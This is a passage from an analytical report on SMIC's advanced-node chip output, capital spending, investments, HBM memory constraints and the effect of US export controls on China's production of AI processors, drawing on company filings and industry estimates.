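SMIC therefore almost certainly did not sell 45,000 7nm-class wafers a month at $10,000 each throughout 2025. At $5,000 each, that volume would be possible, since the other wafers would then average about $720. Patel and colleagues' estimate could also be right if it measures capacity at the end of the year, since newly built lines take about 16 months to win customer approval.

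The 2026 figures are consistent with some growth in SMIC's 7nm-class sales, but not a large jump if those wafers sell for $10,000 each. SMIC's average selling price in the third quarter was about $100 higher than in 2025. If extra 7nm-class wafers caused the whole increase, SMIC would have been selling about 13,000 more of them a month. It also raised some prices on other wafers, so the number was probably smaller, unless 7nm-class wafers sell for much less than $10,000.

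### The largest customer

SMIC doesn't name its customers, but according to its annual report, the largest accounted for 8.0% of revenue in 2025, or about $746 million. The five largest together accounted for 35.8%, or $3.3 billion. At $10,000 a wafer, $746 million would buy about 6,200 wafers a month for a year.

Huawei seems to need more than that. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs, which have two dies each, and almost half a million older 910Bs, which have one. That is about 2.5 million dies. In the middle yield case, they would take 177,000 wafers and cost $1.8 billion, more than twice what any single customer paid SMIC. In the highest-yield case, they would cost about $690 million, which the largest customer's payments could cover, but with almost nothing left for phone processors. Every 10 million phone processors would take another 2,600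 wafers a month at a 70% yield.

Other buyers also take part of SMIC's advanced output. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design skill. Nikkei reports that central and local governments help decide how much each buyer gets, with Huawei first and the AI chip designer Cambricon next. Sales to other buyers explain how SMIC's total 7nm-class revenue could far exceed 8%, but they don't reduce what Huawei itself pays.

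Huawei's orders might reach SMIC through several companies. If SMIC treated those companies as separate customers, the 8.0% limit would not apply to Huawei as a whole. Huawei has ordered from TSMC through Sophgo before, but there is no evidence of a similar arrangement at SMIC.

Low wafer prices could also close the gap. In the middle yield case, Huawei's Ascend dies would fit under the limit at about $4,200 a wafer. This is possible because SMIC's contracts sometimes lower the price when yield is poor. But N+3 wafers need extra processing, which makes them expensive to produce, so SMIC would have to accept thin margins or losses.

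The simplest explanation is that SMIC made fewer Ascend dies in 2025 than SemiAnalysis expected. This is consistent with Nikkei's low output figure, and Huawei still had dies from TSMC to use. The customer figure can't confirm or rule this out, though, because it only caps SMIC's revenue from one buyer, which depends on both price and volume.

### SMIC South's new capital

On 29 December 2025 SMIC announced a $7.778 billion capital increase for SMIC South, the subsidiary that runs its production at 14nm and below. Trivium China's *SMIC to expand 7nm capacity* (2026) treats the increase as funding for 7nm. TrendForce expects the money to go mainly towards new technology and expanding capacity despite the limits on equipment.

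Of the total, $3.577 billion goes into SMIC South's registered capital, which determines each investor's stake and rises from $6.5 billion to $10.077 billion. The remaining $4.2 billion goes into reserves. Both parts are cash, and the split does not indicate how SMIC South will spend it. Investors are paying about $2.17 for each dollar of registered capital, which values the subsidiary at about $22 billion after the increase.

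SMIC will hold 41.6%, according to a notice on the brokerage site Webull. The three phases of the state chip fund, known as the Big Fund, will together hold 32.6%, and Shanghai funds and other investors will hold the rest. The Big Fund's third phase is a new shareholder, so its 8.4% stake implies a payment of about $1.8 billion. TrendForce also names six state-owned banks as investors, but the shareholder list includes no banks, so they probably invest through the funds.

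SMIC itself may be supplying about half the money. Outside investors' share of the equity in SMIC's subsidiaries grew by $2.3 billion in 2025, of which $0.3 billion was profit. Adding the remaining $2.0 billion to the $1.8 billion these investors paid in during the first half of 2026 gives roughly $3.8 billion. The estimate that SMIC supplies half assumes that nearly all of this went to SMIC South and that the investors had paid in full by June. SMIC's own contribution only moves cash within the group, so it cancels out in the consolidated accounts.

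The new capital becomes capex only when SMIC South spends it on buildings or equipment. The accounts record money from investors as financing, and SMIC South could keep it in the bank, repay loans or pay for research, which SMIC expenses as incurred. The group's stated capex fell in the first nine months of 2026, so the new capital had not yet produced a visible surge in spending.

If SMIC South spent all $7.778 billion on new lines, at the group's average of $141,000 per 12-inch wafer of monthly capacity, it would gain about 55,000 wafers a month. The real number would be lower, since advanced lines cost more than the average. Advanced capacity may also be growing outside SMIC South. Nikkei's sources say SMIC first made its 7nm-class chips in Shanghai and that its other co-chief executive, Liang Mong-Song, has helped repeat the approach at its Beijing plants.

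## What do SMIC's figures leave out about China's capacity and the effect of export controls?

SMIC's capex leaves out the money it puts into associates, and everything that Huawei and Hua Hong spend on their own factories.

### Payments into associates

SMIC invested $126 million in associates in 2025, then $958 million in the second quarter of 2026 and $1,306 million in the third. The investments in those two quarters equaled 77% of its stated capex for the same six months. In the third quarter, SMIC's operating cash flow slightly exceeded its stated capex, so the investments in associates explain nearly all of that quarter's $1.3 billion rise in net debt.

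SMIC's filings don't show that it is financing an advanced factory off its books. According to its Shanghai half-year report, the 6.52 billion yuan paid in the first half of 2026 all went into investment funds. SMIC is a limited partner in these funds, so it supplies money but doesn't manage them. Its chipmaking associates, SMIC Ningbo and United Nova Technology, received nothing.

SMIC doesn't name the funds or list what they own. It describes 14 other funds in which it has smaller stakes. Half of them invest in integrated circuits and half in broader "strategic emerging industries". If the new funds are similar, the money could go to toolmakers, materials suppliers, chip designers or factories. SMIC doesn't name any recipients in its third-quarter results either, as 凤凰网 points out.

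At SMIC's average cost for added capacity, $2.26 billion would pay for capacity of about 16,000 12-inch wafers a month, or 3% of its current total. The effect could be larger, because funds pool money from several investors, or it could be zero. Some of the money might return to SMIC's subsidiaries, whose outside shareholders include investment funds. There is no evidence of this, but if it happened, adding the payments to capex would count that money twice.

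SMIC also bought $515 million of stakes in unlisted companies in the first half of 2026. These purchases count neither as capex nor as payments into associates.

### Factories outside SMIC

The largest gap in SMIC's figures is probably Huawei's own factories. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. That is about the same as SMIC's stated capex for 2024, which also included buildings. The Huawei estimate is rough. Patel and colleagues say spending grew by 27% in 2024, which implies about $13 billion over two years, but elsewhere they put Huawei's tool purchases at "over $9B". Some of those tools went to engineers who take them apart to copy them. Huawei created a toolmaker, SiCarrier, for this purpose.

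Patel and colleagues also cite reports of factories dedicated to Huawei, which they believe Huawei owns and runs. Those reports suggested that the factories could together produce more than SMIC in 2026, presumably counting only similar chips. But SMIC was still making all of Huawei's high-volume chips in September 2025, and Epoch AI still says the Ascend 950's logic dies are made with SMIC's N+3 process. Huawei's equipment spending is therefore better evidence of what its factories might produce later than of what they produce now.

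Hua Hong publishes accounts, so its expansion is easier to follow. Its 7nm production is small, and most of its new capacity is for mature specialty chips. The news article *华虹宏力及子公司拟合计逾21亿美元增资无锡三期 建12英寸特色工艺晶圆产线* (陈, 2026) describes a planned third plant in Wuxi with $4.17 billion of registered capital. All the production equipment for the second Wuxi plant had arrived by the end of June 2026.

| Outside SMIC | Reported scale | Comparison with SMIC |
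|---|---|---|
| Huawei's factories | $7.3 billion of equipment in 2024 | Equal to SMIC's stated capex that year |
| Hua Hong, 7nm | Several thousand 12-inch wafers a month expected by end of 2026 | About 1% of SMIC's total capacity |
| Hua Hong, second Wuxi plant | 83,000 12-inch wafers a month when full | 17% of SMIC's total capacity |
| Hua Hong, third Wuxi plant | 55,000 12-inch wafers a month planned | 11% of SMIC's total capacity |

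### How controls distort capex

Export controls give chipmakers a reason to buy equipment before they need it. According to Patel and colleagues, Japan and the Netherlands, whose toolmakers the US rules usually exempt, add matching controls six months later or not at all. In the meantime, Chinese companies rush to order years' worth of machines and pay extra for fast delivery. Many important toolmakers came to earn well over 40% of their revenue in China.

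SMIC doesn't disclose how many machines it has in storage. Any stored machines would be counted in construction in progress, which fell from $13.2 billion at the end of 2025 to about $10.3 billion in June 2026. SMIC put about $5.5 billion of assets into use in those six months, compared with $7.2 billion in all of 2025. It could well have been installing machines bought earlier, which would help explain why capacity kept growing while capex fell. But construction in progress also includes buildings and machines undergoing normal installation, so it gives only an upper limit for stored equipment.

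There is some direct evidence of long waits. In June 2026 SMIC owed 1.69 billion yuan (about $250 million) for assets it had bought more than a year earlier but had not yet finished installing and accepting. That is only the unpaid part of the price, so the assets probably cost more.

The assets that SMIC put into use in the first half of 2026 also added surprisingly little capacity. Monthly capacity rose by the equivalent of 16,800 12-inch wafers, which works out to about $328,000 of new assets per wafer of added monthly capacity, compared with $146,000 in 2025. Some of the difference may be due to timing, but the figure is still $213,000 if we include the third quarter's added capacity and leave out that quarter's new assets.

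About 82% of those assets were in Shanghai, where SMIC first made 7nm-class chips. Advanced lines could explain the high cost, but Shanghai also has the large mature-node project at Lingang, and SMIC doesn't report the two separately.

Advanced lines need more machines partly because SMIC lacks extreme ultraviolet lithography and has to make the finest patterns in several rounds. Epoch AI says that making still denser chips this way would lower throughput and raise costs, but doesn't say by how much. Suppose a chip has 50 printed layers and 10 of them need four exposures instead of one. The total rises from 50 exposures to 80, so the same lithography machines can process 37.5% fewer wafers.

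Buying Chinese-made tools could make SMIC's capex overstate or understate the capacity it adds. If, hypothetically, a domestic tool cost 30% less than an imported one but processed 40% fewer wafers an hour, SMIC would spend less on each tool but 17% more for the same capacity. SMIC's accounts don't separate domestic tools from imported ones or report how fast they run.

SMIC's capital expenditure can rise because the company is expanding, stockpiling or using less productive equipment. It can fall because toolmakers deliver late, as they did in 2026.

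### Memory and packaging

Most AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed next to the logic dies, as well as the logic dies that SMIC makes. The United States announced restrictions on HBM exports to China in December 2024. Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China in the month before the restrictions took effect, according to Patel and colleagues, who put China's total foreign supply at 13 million stacks. That total is enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs.

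Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend processors this year, using several kinds of memory. The 950PR and 950DT are versions of the Ascend 950 with the same logic dies.

| Processor | Estimated 2026 production | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
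| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Chinese HBM thus supports only about one processor in six, and extra logic wafers would not change that. At the middle yield used earlier for SMIC, 10,000 wafers a month would provide enough dies for about 2.4 million Ascend 950s a year after packaging losses, ten times as many as this year's Chinese HBM can supply.

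The shortage should ease as CXMT, China's largest memory maker, expands. Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT's HBM production will grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 two years later. Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a processor, so most of the growth in late 2026 won't raise processor output until 2027.

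Huawei has also partly worked around the HBM shortage by making processors with slower memory, so the shortage limits what its processors can do as well as how many it can make. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make only about 300,000 Ascends in 2026, because they thought slower memory was unsuitable for leading AI models. Epoch AI's estimate is five times as high, and half of those processors are 950PRs. The 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes of data a second to and from memory, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Huawei aims it at the first stage of answering a prompt, which depends more on calculation than on memory speed.

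Packaging, the step that joins the logic and memory, causes further losses. A failed Ascend 910C package can waste two working logic dies and all the memory attached to them. Larger processors will also use more wafers. Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in 2028, but Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to fit only 20% more transistors into the same area. If the rest of the gain came from extra silicon, each processor would need 3.3 times as much logic area, and the same number of wafers would make fewer than a third as many processors. Better designs could reduce the extra area needed.

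Epoch AI considers packaging one of China's strengths, and most of the tools for bonding dies together are not under export controls. It also notes that if Huawei used less memory per unit of computing power, SMIC's wafer output could become the main limit.

### Are the controls failing or working?

Industry observers cited by Ma in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* see SMIC's record third quarter as a sign that China's shift to domestic chips is irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. SMIC has doubled its capacity since 2020 despite being on the Entity List, and its factories are full. The controls may also have brought it customers. China accounted for 90.8% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 86.2% a year earlier.

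Epoch AI thinks the controls have made progress "far harder, slower, and more expensive" for Huawei. It estimates that the processors Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4% of the computing power of those Nvidia makes.

Patel and colleagues support parts of both views. They call the sanctions on SMIC and CXMT "flimsy" because both companies can still expand. But they also conclude that controls have limited China's output of AI chips, mainly by restricting the supply of HBM. They want stricter controls, while the observers in *Global Times* think these would make little difference.

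Export controls target advanced chips, but most of SMIC's recent growth comes from mature ones. Full utilization at factories making power-management chips is therefore weak evidence of whether the controls work.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's supply of usable HBM is 73 times what Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times in 2028. Those who think the controls are failing can therefore argue that the HBM shortage is temporary. However, Epoch AI expects the gap in total computing power to shrink much less, from about 200-fold to 100-fold, because Nvidia's processors are improving faster than Huawei's. This comparison counts only Huawei processors with Chinese HBM.

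SMIC's finances look weak next to TSMC's. TSMC can buy lithography machines that SMIC cannot. The comparison below uses 2025, the latest full year for both companies.

| 2025 | SMIC | TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $9.3 billion | about $122 billion |
| Capex | $8.1 billion | about $41 billion |
| Capex as a share of revenue | 87% | about 33% |
| Gross margin | 21% | about 60% |

SMIC spent far more of its revenue on capex and kept much less of it as gross profit. Export controls could explain both differences if they forced SMIC to use expensive methods, but SMIC is also expanding from a much smaller base and sells mostly mature chips, which fetch lower prices. Its gross margin was still 38% in 2022, two years after the US added it to the Entity List and just before the slump.

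Hua Hong's results also suggest that thin margins are not specific to advanced chips. The company specialises in mature processes, yet its net profit was 4.2% of revenue in the first half of 2026. SMIC's was 11.6% under the same accounting standards, though gains on its fund investments raised that figure.

SMIC's capex fell to 52% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, while its gross margin rose to 25.5%. Anyone who treats high capex as evidence that export controls are failing would have to conclude that the controls began to work in 2026, while anyone who treats thin margins as evidence that they are working would have to conclude that they began to fail that year.

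A better test would compare China's actual output with what it would have been without controls. Patel and colleagues attempt this for HBM. They forecast that China would make 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, and estimate that it could make more than 5 million if it had enough memory for all its advanced logic capacity. That is about seventeen times their forecast, but only about three times Epoch AI's newer estimate of 1.5 million Ascends of all types. Even the threefold gap may be too large, because 5 million 910Cs would need nearly 60,000 wafers a month at the middle yield, before packaging losses. That is all the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have in 2026, and SMIC's 2025 revenue makes it doubtful that the company was close to that level.
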